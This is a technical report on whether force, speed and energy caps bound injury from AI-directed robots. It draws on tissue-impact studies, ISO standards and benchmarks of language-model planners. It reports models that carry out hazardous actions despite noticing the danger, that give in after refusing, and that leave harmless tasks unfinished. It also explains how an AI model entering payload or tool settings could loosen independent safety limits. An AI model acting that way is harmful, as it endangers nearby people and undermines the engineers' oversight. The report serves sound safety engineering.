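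The study also converts the team's earlier results into limits on kinetic energy for each shape. In glancing blows with the heavier specimen, the first cuts or grazes appeared at these energies:

- wedge: 2.68 J
- sheet: 1.10 J
- pointed corner: 0.78 J

A robot limited to one joule, like the one in the opening example, could exceed the threshold for a pointed corner even in a glancing blow to a free hand. The thresholds for straight impacts are less than half as high.

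The figure for the corner may still be too high. The lightest pendulum carried a little over 0.7 J at the lowest speed, and some cuts occurred even at the lowest settings. The team therefore calls for tests at lower energies. It also warns that its thresholds do not rule out injury entirely and apply only to similar contact surfaces. It expects human thresholds to be no higher, because pig tissue is so robust.

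However, a cut in these studies may be minor. The team did not grade cuts by depth, so one no worse than a paper cut counts the same as a deep one. In the glancing tests, only 7 of the 1,080 impacts injured a tendon, which would need medical attention. Kirschner and colleagues suggest that roboticists might one day accept superficial cuts if they are unlikely enough, although current standards do not.

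### Choosing limits for a sharp tool

Strong evidence shows that a force cap alone does not bound injury from sharp objects. The same force can leave a mark or open the skin, depending on the object's shape, and a knife can enter soft material at forces the standard allows for blunt contact. The screwdriver and breadboard trials suggest that low mass and low speed can make some sharp contacts mild, but the exact limits will remain uncertain until someone tests them on human tissue. An engineer using such limits also has to know what shape the robot is holding and whether a hand could be trapped, so limits on mass and speed have to be combined with those conditions.

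Even well-tested limits on mass and speed would cover only the initial impact. In the drop tests, the weight stayed on the specimen after the impact but pressed with only about 6 to 36 N, and the team attributes the injuries to the impact. The arm in the opening example pressed the screwdriver against the technician's hand with 40 N and could have kept pushing. None of the new energy thresholds would have stopped it, because they limit only kinetic energy.

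## Whether permitted actions can add up to an injury

A cap compares the current force, speed or energy with a fixed number and keeps no record of what came before. Harm can therefore build up in the body over many permitted contacts. It can also come from two permitted contacts at once, or from something the robot moved earlier and is no longer touching.

### Repeated contact

The volunteers in Mainz and Magdeburg felt only a few painful loads at each place on the body, but a robot that brushes a worker's forearm once every 20-second cycle makes 1,440 contacts in eight hours.

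The Magdeburg team's pendulum struck the same spot about every five seconds, so the researchers had to consider the effect of repetition. They found no clear evidence in earlier studies that loads in such quick succession shift the pain threshold. This is mildly reassuring, but they did not run their own experiment to check it, and all but the last blow in each series were too weak to hurt. With the slower press, they waited at least 45 seconds between tests, which they considered long enough to rule out any influence.

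Pain researchers study a related effect called temporal summation, in which the same stimulus hurts more when it is repeated quickly. *Pathophysiology of subacromial pain syndrome*, a study of a shoulder condition, describes a typical test. The researcher presses once on the most painful point, and the patient rates the pain from 0 to 100. The researcher then makes ten identical presses at one-second intervals, and the patient rates the pain again. The usual explanation is that slow-conducting nerve fibres make cells in the spinal cord respond more strongly with each repetition. *Protocol for a Prospective Cohort Study on Determinants of Outcomes*, a plan for a study of back surgery, spaces threshold measurements 30 seconds apart to avoid this effect.

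These findings are compatible with the Magdeburg team's conclusion, because a threshold is the force at which pain begins, whereas summation concerns how much a press hurts above that force. The intervals also differ, at one second and five seconds. *Biopsychosocial Aspects in Individuals* uses ten presses at each participant's own pain threshold, which is close to what a robot working at a pain-based limit would do, but it associates the build-up of pain with certain chronic pain disorders. *Validation of a spring loaded probe* compares one three-second press with ten presses of about one second each, so its result reflects both repetition and total duration. A robot that pressed once a second at the standard's pressure limit might well hurt more with each press. But all these tests measure pain, which can increase without more damage.

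The closest evidence on damage is the small number of bruises in Mainz, which appeared only from the second round on. Repetition may have caused them, but bruises can take hours to show, so some may date from the first round.

A simple model shows what an engineer would need to know. Suppose that each contact adds an amount of damage d, and that a share r of the existing damage remains when the next contact comes. After many contacts, the total approaches

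d + r × d + r² × d + … = d / (1 − r)

If the tissue recovers almost completely between contacts, r is close to zero and the total stays close to d. If nine-tenths of the damage remains at the next contact, the total approaches ten times d. If nothing heals during the shift, r equals 1 and the total grows with every contact. A limit on each contact therefore bounds the total only if something also limits how often contacts happen. An energy tank does not limit how often they happen, because it refills whenever the arm brakes.

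The volunteer studies did not measure r. ISO's draft report on moving machine parts deals with the problem more crudely by setting a lower force limit for impacts that may recur than for those that happen at most once a day.

### Sustained contact

The standard's quasi-static limits are meant for sustained pressing, but the experiments behind its pressure limits did not hold the load steady. In Mainz, the load increased until the volunteer reported pain, which took about 12 seconds for a person with the median threshold at the index finger. Such a test cannot show whether a steady load just below the threshold would begin to hurt after five minutes or damage tissue after an hour.

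Much lower pressures can cause injury if they last for hours. Patients who cannot turn over in bed develop pressure sores from a mattress that presses on them with roughly 1 N/cm², because the pressure restricts blood flow. A trapped worker will normally be free long before that, but only if there is a way to get out, so the release switch that DGUV asks for matters more here than the exact pressure limit.

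Zanella and colleagues are more concerned about intentional contact, such as when a worker and a robot carry a part together or the worker guides the arm by hand. They warn that prolonged or repeated loading of tissues, joints and muscles could cause strain and overuse injuries, which existing standards do not address. They present this as a gap for future research and do not estimate how common such injuries might be.

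If a worker guides a robot arm that resists with 30 N, and the hand is 60 cm from the shoulder, the shoulder may have to supply a torque of 18 newton-metres. The force on the palm is far below the standard's limit of 140 N and will not injure it. Several hundred repetitions may injure the shoulder, but the standard's limits describe only the tissue under the contact. Ergonomists who assess repetitive manual work usually consider force together with posture, frequency and recovery time.

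### Two contacts at once

The Mainz and Magdeburg teams loaded one place on the body at a time, and the contact formula includes only one robot mass, one body mass and one spring. Zanella and colleagues call for models that include the body's chain of bones and joints, partly to capture contact at several points. Until such models exist, elementary mechanics is the best guide.

Two robot arms can together exceed a force limit that each one obeys, depending on how they push. If both press down side by side on a hand resting on a bench, with 140 N each, the bench pushes back with 280 N, twice the limit for sustained pressure. Each arm measures only its own 140 N, so neither detects a violation. If the arms instead squeeze the hand from opposite sides with 140 N each, the compression is the same as when one arm presses the hand against the bench with 140 N, because the bench then pushes back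 with 140 N. Contacts at different places can also bend or twist the joint between them, and the standard has no limit for that.

A second contact may follow the first. Zanella and colleagues point out that a robot much heavier than the body part keeps most of its energy after an impact, and that this can cause further motion. Suppose a robot with an effective mass of 20 kg hits a free hand at 1 m/s. With the standard's values for the hand, the peak force is 209 N, which is below the impact limit of 280 N. At that moment the hand is moving at 0.97 m/s, and if the tissue springs back perfectly it leaves the robot at 1.94 m/s. If it then hits a fixed shelf, the contact formula gives a force of up to

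1.94 × √(0.6 × 75,000) ≈ 410 N

This is an upper estimate, because tissue absorbs some energy and the arm's muscles slow the hand. But the robot would have passed its test even though the impact with the shelf would have been harder than the impact with the robot.

AI models already control two-armed robots. *LEASH* describes a commercial service, released in October 2026, whose model can operate such robots without having encountered them before. An engineer can limit the arms' combined force by setting a shared limit, so that each arm may press with only 70 N when the other is also in contact, or by letting only one arm move while a person is within reach. Both methods require a safety function that covers the two arms together.

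### Harm that passes through the surroundings

The 2010 edition of ISO 12100 sorts hazards into ten groups, which gives a sense of how much harm does not come from contact. The examples below are illustrations and are not taken from the standard.

| Hazard group | Example with a robot | Do contact limits address it? |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical | The arm hits a hand, or a jar falls from a shelf | The hit, but not the fall |
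| Electrical | The robot leaves a plugged-in blender beside a wet sink | No |
| Thermal | The robot hands someone a hot pan | No |
| Noise | The robot leaves a grinder running | No |
| Vibration | A worker steadies a part while the robot sands it | No |
| Radiation | The robot leaves an ultraviolet lamp on | No |
| Materials and substances | The robot pours a cleaning product into the wrong container | No |
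| Ergonomic | A worker guides a stiff arm all day | No |
| Environment of use | Steam clouds the robot's camera | No |
| Combinations | A worker does heavy, repetitive work with the robot in a hot room | No |

Contact limits address part of one group of hazards. Counting the groups exaggerates how much the limits miss, since crushing and impact are among the main dangers of a robot arm and ultraviolet lamps are not. Burns and electric shocks also fall outside the narrower question of whether the limits bound mechanical injury from the robot or anything it holds. The falling jar is harder to exclude because the injury is mechanical and the robot caused it, although the jar had already left the gripper.

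### A jar on a chopping board

A hypothetical kitchen robot has the same caps as the arm in the opening example: 250 mm/s, 50 N, one joule, and a gripper that touches people over at least one square centimetre. The other numbers are invented. The robot's arm has an effective mass of 5 kg, and a 1 kg chopping board lies on a shelf 60 cm above the worktop.

Someone asks the robot to clear the worktop, and it puts a 2 kg stoneware jar on top of the board on the shelf. Twenty minutes later, the person is rolling out dough below the shelf and asks for the board.

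| Motion | Speed (m/s) | Force on the object (N) | Kinetic energy (J) | Caps exceeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift the jar | 0.10 | 20 | 0.035 | None |
| Set the jar down on the board | 0.05 | 20 | 0.009 | None |
| Take hold of the board | 0.05 | 10 | 0.006 | None |
| Pull the board off the shelf | 0.10 | 12 | 0.040 | None |

As the board comes off the shelf, the jar tips and falls 60 cm onto the person's hand on the worktop, though the gripper never touches the person. The jar hits at 3.4 m/s with almost 12 J of energy, about 14 times the speed cap and 12 times the energy cap. The contact formula gives a force of about 1,300 N and a compression of 18 mm. The formula isn't accurate at that much compression, but the force it gives is in the range in which most fingers broke when clamped in a car window.

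The robot itself supplied this energy when it lifted the jar. It did so slowly, and the energy remained stored in the jar's height, which a cap on kinetic energy does not count. An engineer could add a cap on that too. If m is the object's mass, g the acceleration due to gravity and h the height above any place where a person's hand might be, then

fall energy = m × g × h

To keep this below one joule, the robot could hold a 2 kg jar no more than 5 cm above the worktop, so it could not use the shelf for anything heavy. A much less restrictive rule would be to check that nothing is standing on an object before moving it. This plan-level check requires the robot to have the jar's location. The safety gates in *LEASH*, for example, receive current camera images but only the last five actions. The gate that screens new requests also receives earlier requests. After 20 minutes of other work, the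 jar's placement would no longer be among those five actions.

Other household accidents follow the same pattern, but the energy comes from a different source. A robot can carry a pot of hot soup gently to the edge of a table, where the next person to pass knocks it over. It can switch on a 2 kW heater with a push of a few newtons, and the heater gives out 2,000 J every second. If a blanket is touching the heater, a fire may start long after the arm has stopped, and the arm's emergency stop will not turn the heater off. If the robot leaves a box in front of a door, the box could block someone's escape in a later fire.

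### Whether planners notice a dangerous order

The model that plans the robot's work might prevent such accidents if the caps cannot. Researchers have tested whether it does, using tasks in which every step is ordinary but the order or the surroundings make one dangerous.

*SafeMind* (2025) introduced a benchmark of 5,558 samples, of which 498 concern the order of steps. Each of the 498 combines a picture with an instruction to do three or four jobs, such as turning on a stove, filling a pot and chopping vegetables. The instruction may give the jobs in the wrong order or in no particular order. The model has to work out a safe order, such as one that avoids heating an empty pot. A language model then judges the plan.

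The seven models tested kept to a safe order in 31% to 64% of cases, although they completed 85% to almost 100% of the tasks. GPT-4o completed 99.8% but worked safely in only 61%. When the danger was visible only in the picture, such as a cat inside a microwave the robot had to switch on, the models avoided it in only 10% to 29% of cases.

The software around a model also affects its safety rate. GPT-4o's rate on the ordering tasks ranged from 15% to 67% across five existing planning frameworks. The lowest figure came from a framework that divides a task into parts and plans each part independently. This resembles the jar accident, in which each request made sense but nobody considered the two together. A new framework with safety checks at every stage reached 79%, though it used safety rules the team had taken from 300 other tasks in the same benchmark.

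*SafeRelBench* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested almost exactly the mistake with the chopping board. It has 248 simulated household tasks in which the danger comes from one object supporting, containing or being close to another, and 259 control tasks without such a relation. The model chooses one action at a time. A program checks whether the required precaution was in place before each risky action, so it detects dangerous steps even when the final result is good. The table gives the results for four of the seven models on tasks in which one object stands on another.

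| Model | Completed | Completed safely | Controls completed | Controls completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 79% | 49% | 94% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 44% | 99% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69% | 40% | 97% | 93% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 37% | 89% | 84% |

Even the best of these models did more than a third of its completed tasks unsafely, although every model was instructed to pay special attention to safety. Specific safety tips helped some models, but the effect was uneven, and sometimes the models finished fewer tasks. GPT-5.4 completed only 3% of the controls for containment safely, but these controls are less informative because they included other hazards.

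Better planning does not remove the problem. In *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 12,279 tasks and tested 23 models on 1,044 of the harder ones. In one task, the robot has to put down a knife when a child is nearby. It can achieve the goal by leaving the knife on the table, which is dangerous, or by putting it in a drawer. A program checks every plan against a list of danger conditions that the model is not given. The best planner, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, failed to produce a workable plan for only 0.4% of tasks but produced a dangerous one for about 28%.

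They found that a simple product describes the results well:

share of safe, workable plans ≈ share of workable plans × share of plans that avoid danger

If half of a model's plans work and half avoid danger, about a quarter do both. Making all its plans workable would double the share that do both without making the model any more careful. Roughly this happened among 18 open models of increasing size, where the share of workable plans ranged from 0.4% to 99.3% but the share that avoided danger ranged only from 38% to 57%. Three proprietary reasoning models avoided danger more often, in 71% to 81% of their plans. Models tended to do worse when the safe plan needed more extra steps. Some of the dangers were social, such as breaches of privacy, so the figures are not rates of physical injury.

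Newer models are better at this, but not uniformly. In *SayDo*, Alt (2026) gave six of them eleven harmless-sounding tasks with a hazard in the surroundings. In one, the robot is holding a flammable aerosol can above a hob it has just switched on, and someone asks it to put the can down in front of itself. The models took the unsafe action in 14% of cases when they only answered chat questions about a robot, but in 47% when they controlled a simulated arm. These figures include cases where a model first refused but gave in when the operator insisted.

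The increase came from the three models with openly available weights, which acted unsafely in 80% to 90% of the runs with the simulated arm. The two OpenAI models acted unsafely in at most 10% of runs in every setting, and Claude Fable 5.2 did so in 11% to 31%, depending on the setting. But the OpenAI models left at least a fifth of the harmless control tasks unfinished when they controlled a robot. The differences between individual models are uncertain because the test used only eleven tasks and one simulated arm.

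In 73% of the unsafe runs across all settings, the models had pointed out the danger before acting. In a laboratory task, the arm knocks over a bacterial culture and then has to put away a tube standing in the spill. The safe response is to stop and tell someone. The four models that reached this point carried on in 39 of 40 runs with the simulated arm.

*LEASH* also tests memory across separate requests. In one example, the robot moves a pan off the heat onto a wooden board, and then someone asks it to put the pan in their hands. Six leading models caused harm in 9% to 77% of runs, but these figures cover all five benchmark categories, including malicious instructions, and count near misses such as carrying a knife over someone's hand.

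Real kitchens contain more than one hazard at a time, so *CAPSafe* (2026) uses scenes with an average of 12 hazards and 96 objects, and tasks that take 21 steps. *EMBGuard* (2026) tests its safety checks on IS-Bench, which has 388 hazards in 161 scenarios and includes conditions that must hold immediately before an action. *PlanGuard* (2026) examines complete plans before the robot starts, because danger can arise from how one step depends on another.

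These percentages are not accident rates, because the researchers filled their benchmarks with hazards and ran most of the tests in simulation. But an engineer who wants to bound harm cannot rely on a planner that misses a tenth of the hazards in its tests, let alone half.

### The reply from machine safety

A safety engineer could object that nobody expected contact limits to stop a jar from falling. In machine safety, that is the job of the risk assessment. Under ISO 12100, the engineer looks for hazards in all ten groups, estimates the risk of each, removes what they can through design, guards against what is left, and warns people about the remainder. ISO 10218-2 applies the same reasoning to the whole application. On this view, the jar accident shows a fault in the assessment, which allowed heavy storage above a place where people work.

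The objection is correct, and some remedies do not depend on the model detecting the danger. A raised edge on the shelf would hold the jar back. An engineer can mount the arm so that it cannot reach the shelf or the space in front of the exit, and a timer on the heater works whatever the robot does. In a workshop with a dozen known parts, these measures may be enough. But they protect people by changing the surroundings, so anyone who defends the caps this way accepts that the caps alone do not bound this kind of harm.

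The assessment is much harder in a home. ISO 10218-2 does not apply there, and the manufacturer has to assess the risks before knowing what is on the customer's shelves. With 30 objects and 10 places to put them, a robot has 300 possible placements and 90,000 ordered pairs of placements. The jar accident needed only one placement and one removal. Nobody can inspect every combination, so the manufacturer has to use general rules, such as keeping heavy objects below worktop height. An arm can enforce that rule without the AI model, because it can weigh an object as it lifts it. For rules about hot, fragile or flammable objects, the robot usually has to recognise what it is holding.

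## Whether the limits still hold when the AI changes the task or the tool

A robot carrying a large box of paper tissues is less dangerous than one carrying a small, hot metal bolt. The introduction to ISO 10218-2 (ISO, 2025) uses this example to explain why similar installations can pose different levels of risk. Engineers therefore have to assess the whole application, including the workpieces and the task program. An AI-directed robot may switch between such loads from one minute to the next.

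Under a literal reading of the definition, every new request is a new application that nobody has assessed. Engineers can avoid this by defining the application as a range of tasks and objects and assessing the worst of them, as they might for a packing robot that handles forty products. This is a reasonable reading of the standard, but it works only if something keeps the robot within that range.

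### What a new object or request changes

The table shows how a single change can invalidate an assessment. The arm has an effective mass of 5.5 kg with an empty gripper. The force limits come from the standard, but the changes are hypothetical.

| What the engineer assumed | What the AI model does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The gripper is empty | Picks up a 3 kg part | The permitted speed towards a clamped hand falls from 0.44 to 0.35 m/s |
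| At least 1 cm² touches the person | Picks up a tray with an edge of 0.2 cm² | The permitted sustained force on the back of a hand falls from 140 to 38 N |
| The gripper stops 15 cm from a wall | Holds a box that sticks out 10 cm | The gap shrinks to 5 cm, half of what ISO 13854 requires to avoid crushing a hand |
| Only hands and arms are within reach | Passes a part to a worker who is kneeling | The sustained force limit falls from 140 N to 65 N, the limit for the face |

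Several of these changes may happen at once. If the arm brings the 3 kg part to the kneeling worker, the permitted speed falls to 0.08 m/s, less than a fifth of the original. A request can also change the kind of contact even when the object stays the same. If a worker asks the robot to hold a part steady while they file it, an assessment based on occasional bumps no longer fits the job.

### How long a new assessment takes

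Kirschner and colleagues timed their collision tests to estimate how long a new assessment takes. Preparing the device and the robot for one contact point took about half an hour. Changing the speed took about three minutes, and repeating an impact three times took just over one minute. They needed about six rounds of these repeated impacts, each at a different speed, to find the fastest speed that kept the force within the limit. Including preparation and five speed changes, the total is 52 minutes for one contact point and one body part.

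A small installation with three contact points and two relevant body parts needs six such tests, which take 5.22 hours. That time excludes pressure measurements, which matter most for a new tool, and any changes to the robot's path. Kirschner and colleagues conclude that even a minor change can take up to a working day, and that repeating the tests after every change makes flexible workplaces uneconomical.

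They had in mind workplaces that people rearrange from time to time. At 5.22 hours per assessment, a robot that takes on 12 new jobs in an eight-hour shift would need almost 63 hours of tests. According to Modern Robotics' *Leader spotlight* (2026), Figure AI, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, reported that its robots had completed 237 of 420 household trials in 30 homes where they had not trained. Separate assessments for all 420 trials would take almost 2,200 hours, more than a year of full-time work. This only indicates the scale of the problem, because ISO 10218 does not apply to homes and many of the trials were probably alike.

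Engineers can reduce the work by not testing an object that is lighter and blunter than one they have already tested in the same place at the same speed. The force maps that Kirschner and colleagues propose would also give engineers a better starting speed. But even if a map cut the number of rounds from six to two, each test would still take 35 minutes, because the map wouldn't shorten the half-hour of preparation.

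A factory could avoid most of the preparation by keeping a measuring device beside the robot. Before working near people, the arm could strike the device three times with each new tool, which would take about a minute. This would test the tool in only one posture, however, and in the hand tests by Kirschner and colleagues, one arm's impact force differed by up to 135 N between two positions.

### What the AI model cannot change

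Safety-rated functions don't depend on the task, so they remain valid when it changes. A speed monitor set to 250 mm/s will, if it works, stop the arm at any higher speed, whether the model is using the arm to stack boxes or wipe a table.

The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 required performance level d for safety-related controls in general. According to IBF Solutions, the new edition sets a default level for each function. The default is still d for reduced speed and for the protective stop, which guards and sensors trigger. For the emergency stop, which a person triggers, the default is c, which allows up to three dangerous failures per million hours. An engineer may choose a different level after a more comprehensive risk assessment, but that assessment is hard to do if nobody knows what tasks the robot will perform. Nelson Shea of the manufacturer Universal Robots wrote that every robot maker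 had gaps to close before meeting the new requirements.

Hardware that cannot exceed the caps, as in the small robots of Class I, gives the strongest protection against the model's choices. But their maximum force of 50 N can hold up only about 5 kg, including the gripper, so most general-purpose robots will belong to Class II. Their caps depend on safety functions and therefore on settings. KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218*, an interview published by a maker of robot controls, says the standard now requires safety-rated speed monitoring for Class II robots in manual reduced-speed mode, in which people often stand within the robot's reach.

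### Correct limits with the wrong settings

The model cannot change a speed cap, but it can have the robot pick up an object that extends far enough to move faster than the cap. A speed monitor typically checks the tool centre point, whose position the engineer enters in the settings. Suppose this point is 20 cm from the axis of the wrist and moves at the maximum 0.25 m/s as the wrist turns. If the robot picks up a rod that extends 40 cm beyond that point, the far end of the rod is 60 cm from the axis and moves at 0.75 m/s, three times the cap. The monitor registers no violation because the point it checks is still moving at 0.25 m/s.

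Load causes a similar problem for force limits. Many arms estimate contact force by comparing the torque in their joints with the torque they would expect from their own weight and the load. If the load in the settings is wrong, the arm mistakes part of a person's push for weight. With a force cap of 50 N, an arm that presses slowly downwards stops when the true force reaches

50 N + (actual load − load in the settings) × g

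where g is the acceleration due to gravity. An arm that holds an unregistered 2 kg part therefore stops at about 70 N instead of 50 N. When the arm pushes upwards, the error has the opposite sign. If the robot puts down a 2 kg part that remains in the settings, it can push up against a hand with 70 N. Entering the heaviest possible load is therefore not a safe default, since an error in either direction loosens the limit for some motions.

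Part 2 of the standard has separate clauses on the tool centre point, the payload and the parameters of safety functions. An AI-controlled robot needs new values for these whenever it changes tools. If the AI model enters them, it gains indirect control over the safety functions that were supposed to be independent of it. A safer design lets the robot choose only from a few configurations that an engineer has tested, and uses a coded connector on each tool to confirm the choice.

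### Protecting the settings

Anyone who can edit the settings can also remove a limit, which is the main reason robot safety now includes cybersecurity. The American National Standards Institute's overview, *ISO 10218-1:2025*, lists new cybersecurity requirements "to the extent that it applies to industrial robot safety". Changing a force limit from 50 N to 500 N endangers people, while stealing production data does not.

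The AI model needs the same restrictions as an outside intruder. It often runs on a networked computer and may be able to write and execute code, so it should not have permission to change safety settings. ANSI also describes an operating-mode selector that people can lock with a key or replace with access codes. If the model had such a code, it could switch the robot to a mode with different protections.

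An attacker may not need to change the robot's settings, because a misleading label or a spoken command could cause the model to pick up a blade. The speed and force caps would still hold, but the engineer would have chosen them for a different tool.

### When stopping is dangerous

Most robot safety functions end with a stop. When a fixed arm loses power, its brakes hold it in place, which is usually the safest result unless someone is trapped. But the arm may still drop its load. IBF Solutions notes that the new standard adds a safety function for normal stops, such as at the end of a shift, which could, for example, keep the robot from unintentionally releasing its load.

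A humanoid has a more basic problem, because it needs power to stay upright. If it topples like a rigid, uniform post of height L, the speed of its top when it has fallen to height y is

v = √(3 × g × (L − y))

If a humanoid 1.7 m tall lost power and toppled without bending, its head would hit the head of a seated person, about 1.2 m above the floor, at 3.8 m/s. If the robot weighs 60 kg, its effective mass at the top is a third of that, or 20 kg, and the impact energy is almost 150 J. The speed is 15 times the cap for the arm in the opening example, and the energy is 150 times the cap. A robot whose knees buckled would fall differently and might not reach as far, but cutting the power would still release much more energy than the caps allow the motors to supply.

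The robot could instead crouch or sit down before switching off. Its balance controller would then have to keep working during the emergency, which makes it part of the safety function, so it would need a proven level of reliability. Reliability is much harder to prove for software that coordinates dozens of joints than for a switch that cuts the power. Engineers could also stop the arms while the legs keep balancing, or keep people at a distance greater than the robot's height.

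Arms on wheeled bases don't usually fall when they lose power, but they can tip over if they brake too hard. The highest safe deceleration is

a = g × b / h

where h is the height of the centre of mass and b its horizontal distance from the front edge of the base. With b = 25 cm and h = 80 cm, the robot can brake at 3.1 m/s² and stop from 1.5 m/s within 37 cm. If a load moves the centre of mass 10 cm forward and 20 cm up, the limit falls to 1.5 m/s² and the stopping distance grows to 77 cm. These figures are invented, but they show that an AI model can make a tested stop unsafe just by choosing what to carry and how high to hold it.

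### Standards for robots that move around

Part 2 of ISO 10218 covers an arm on a mobile platform but excludes hazards from the platform's movement. Other standards cover some of what it excludes, but ISO wrote in its proposal for a new standard that none of the existing ones covered balancing robots in industry. The standard for driverless trucks excludes these robots, ISO 10218 does not cover mobility, and ISO 13482 does not address industrial workplaces.

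The new standard, ISO 25785-1, will cover legged and wheeled robots that "could become unstable in the absence of power". It was still a working draft in June 2025, according to ISO (2025). By mid-2026, ISO had sent out a committee draft for comments. DIN lists a parallel European project that began in January 2026. ISO 25785-1 covers only the robot itself. Questions about tools and tasks would belong in a separate second part on applications, which ISO plans to produce.

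| Standard | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218, Parts 1 and 2 | Industrial arms and their applications, without mobility hazards | Revised in February 2025 |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial robots that have to balance | Committee draft |
| ISO standard for other industrial mobile robots | Ground robots that don't have to balance | Working draft |
| ANSI/A3 R15.08 | Industrial mobile robots in the United States | Part 3 dates from 2026 |
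| ISO 13482 | Personal care robots | First published in 2014; the revision extends it to service robots in general |

ISO also limits the separate draft for other mobile robots to workplaces closed to the public. That draft excludes balancing robots, which ISO 25785-1 covers. According to ANSI, Part 3 of the American standard covers the user's responsibilities in the specific place where the robot operates. This helps when a mobile robot moves to a new aisle or workshop, since the user is more likely than the manufacturer to know what is there.

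Standards also take much longer to change than AI models. The 2025 revision of ISO 10218 took almost eight years, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). A standard therefore has to cover any model that might control the robot, and it is easier to write such a standard for a speed monitor than for the model's judgment.

### The new European regulation

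Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, which replaces the Machinery Directive in January 2027, addresses changing behaviour more directly than the directive does. Control systems with "self-evolving behaviour" must not make a machine act outside its defined task and movement space, and the manufacturer's risk assessment must cover how that behaviour is intended to develop. An independent body must assess self-evolving machine-learning systems that perform safety functions.

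These rules suit a robot with tasks defined in advance, but are harder to apply to one sold to do whatever its owner asks. It is also debatable whether a model "evolves" if its parameters stay fixed while it makes new plans. A manufacturer that keeps the AI model out of the safety functions has a good argument that the requirement for independent assessment does not apply.

Under the regulation, anyone who makes a "substantial modification" after sale, including a purely digital one, takes on the manufacturer's obligations for the part they changed. The term covers only changes that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, that create a new hazard or increase a risk, and that require significant new protective measures. Connecting a general-purpose model to an arm that was sold to run a fixed program might meet this definition, but picking up a different box rarely would.

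The presumption of conformity for machines built to ISO 10218 still rests on the old directive, whose requirements do not mention self-evolving behaviour.

### The lawsuit against Figure AI

A dispute over one humanoid robot shows how much safety depends on safeguards outside the AI model. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports that Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, sued the company in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025. He alleges that Figure fired him days after he raised safety concerns with its executives.

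The complaint describes impact tests on the company's Figure 02 robot. Landymore's *Whistleblower Says He Was Fired for Warning Execs* reports that Gruendel claims the impacts were twenty times the pain threshold and estimates that the robot could exert more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult skull. The complaint also alleges that a malfunctioning robot narrowly missed an employee and left a quarter-inch-deep gash in a steel refrigerator door.

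A Figure spokesperson told CNBC that the company had dismissed Gruendel for "poor performance", and called the claims "falsehoods that Figure will thoroughly discredit in court". According to the complaint, as summarized by the French law firm DDG in *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), the company had given a "change in direction" as the reason. In early December 2026, Modern Robotics reported that no court had tested the claims at trial.

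The force figures are hard to interpret without knowing the body part they refer to. With the pain-based impact limits that Behrens and colleagues propose, twenty times the threshold would be 1,400 N at the back of the neck and 7,800 N at the fingertip. Even if the figures are right, they describe what the robot did in a test. A powerful robot can still work within contact limits if safety-rated functions restrain it.

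The allegations about safeguards are therefore more relevant to the limits than those about strength. According to DDG's summary, Gruendel accuses the company of abandoning safety certification work, removing a safety feature because of how it looked, and having no formal system for recording incidents and near misses. Gruendel had also recommended keeping a certified emergency stop. Figure rejects the lawsuit's allegations as a whole. The legal claims concern retaliation, so the court could decide the case without establishing how hard the robot hits or how well its safeguards work.

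### Restricting tools and zones

The simplest way to handle changing tasks is to give the robot fewer choices. An engineer might allow five tools, test each at three contact points for two body parts, and finish in about 26 hours. If the arm can hold only tools with a matching connector, the model cannot make it pick up a stray screwdriver. Safety-rated limits on the arm's position can also keep it away from walls and people's heads.

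Restricting the robot's tools preserves most of the original assessment. The model can still choose the order of tasks, recognise parts and recover from mistakes, which may be enough for a factory. The restriction is a poor solution for a household robot, whose owner expects it to handle cutlery, toys and shopping. It also doesn't control how the robot uses the tools it has. A scraper may be harmless when its flat side touches a hand but cut when the robot turns it on edge, so the engineer has to test the worst orientation.

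A robot can also keep its distance when it holds something that nobody has tested. ISO 10218 calls this speed and separation monitoring. The robot stops before a person can reach it, so the shape of the tool no longer determines whether a contact is safe. The required distance is roughly

distance = person's speed × (reaction time + stopping time) + robot's speed × reaction time + braking distance + margin for error

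Suppose a person approaches at 1.6 m/s, the robot moves at 0.25 m/s, and it needs 0.1 seconds to react and 0.2 seconds to stop. With a 10 cm margin, the distance is about 63 cm, plus however far any tool extends beyond the monitored point. A reliable monitor with this setting would have stopped the arm in the opening example well before the screwdriver touched the technician. It would also have kept the robot from helping with any job that required the technician's hands near the bracket.

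### Sensing the load and the shape

A robot can weigh an object by lifting it slightly and comparing the joint torques before and after. If the weight differs from the value in its settings, the robot can put the object down or switch to a slower configuration. The weight alone does not show where the object's centre of mass is, so the robot may have to tilt the object and measure again.

Contact area is much harder to measure. A camera that resolves one millimetre per pixel would show the edge of the screwdriver as a line one pixel wide, and the robot's own fingers might hide it. Touch sensors on the arm do not cover the tool. A safe system therefore has to treat an unidentified object as sharp until it has good evidence that the object is blunt. The camera's mistakes then matter mainly when it classifies a sharp object as blunt, so an engineer would have to measure how often that happens.

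### Adapting the limits during work

If the robot knows its load, tool and surroundings, it can change its limits as it works. Kirschner and colleagues think the next step towards simpler installation is to build their force maps into the robot's controller. A manufacturer could measure a map once for each type of robot, and every customer could use it. But a map made with an empty gripper would not be valid when the gripper holds a 3 kg load, and a map of forces does not show the pressure under an edge.

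Any such system needs a rule for what may change the limits. One sensible rule would let the AI model request a stricter limit at any time, but allow only safety-rated signals to relax one. The robot would start with the limits for a clamped face and an unknown tool. If a coded connector confirmed a blunt tool and a light curtain confirmed that only hands could reach the work area, the safety controller would select the higher limits for hands. If either signal were lost, the controller would return to the lower limits.

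With this rule, a mistaken request from the model can make the robot slower but not more dangerous than the safety-rated signals allow. However, these signals have to cover everything that matters for safety. A light curtain can detect that a hand has entered the work area but not whether the hand is trapped, so the robot has to treat any hand as trapped and keep to the lower speed this requires.
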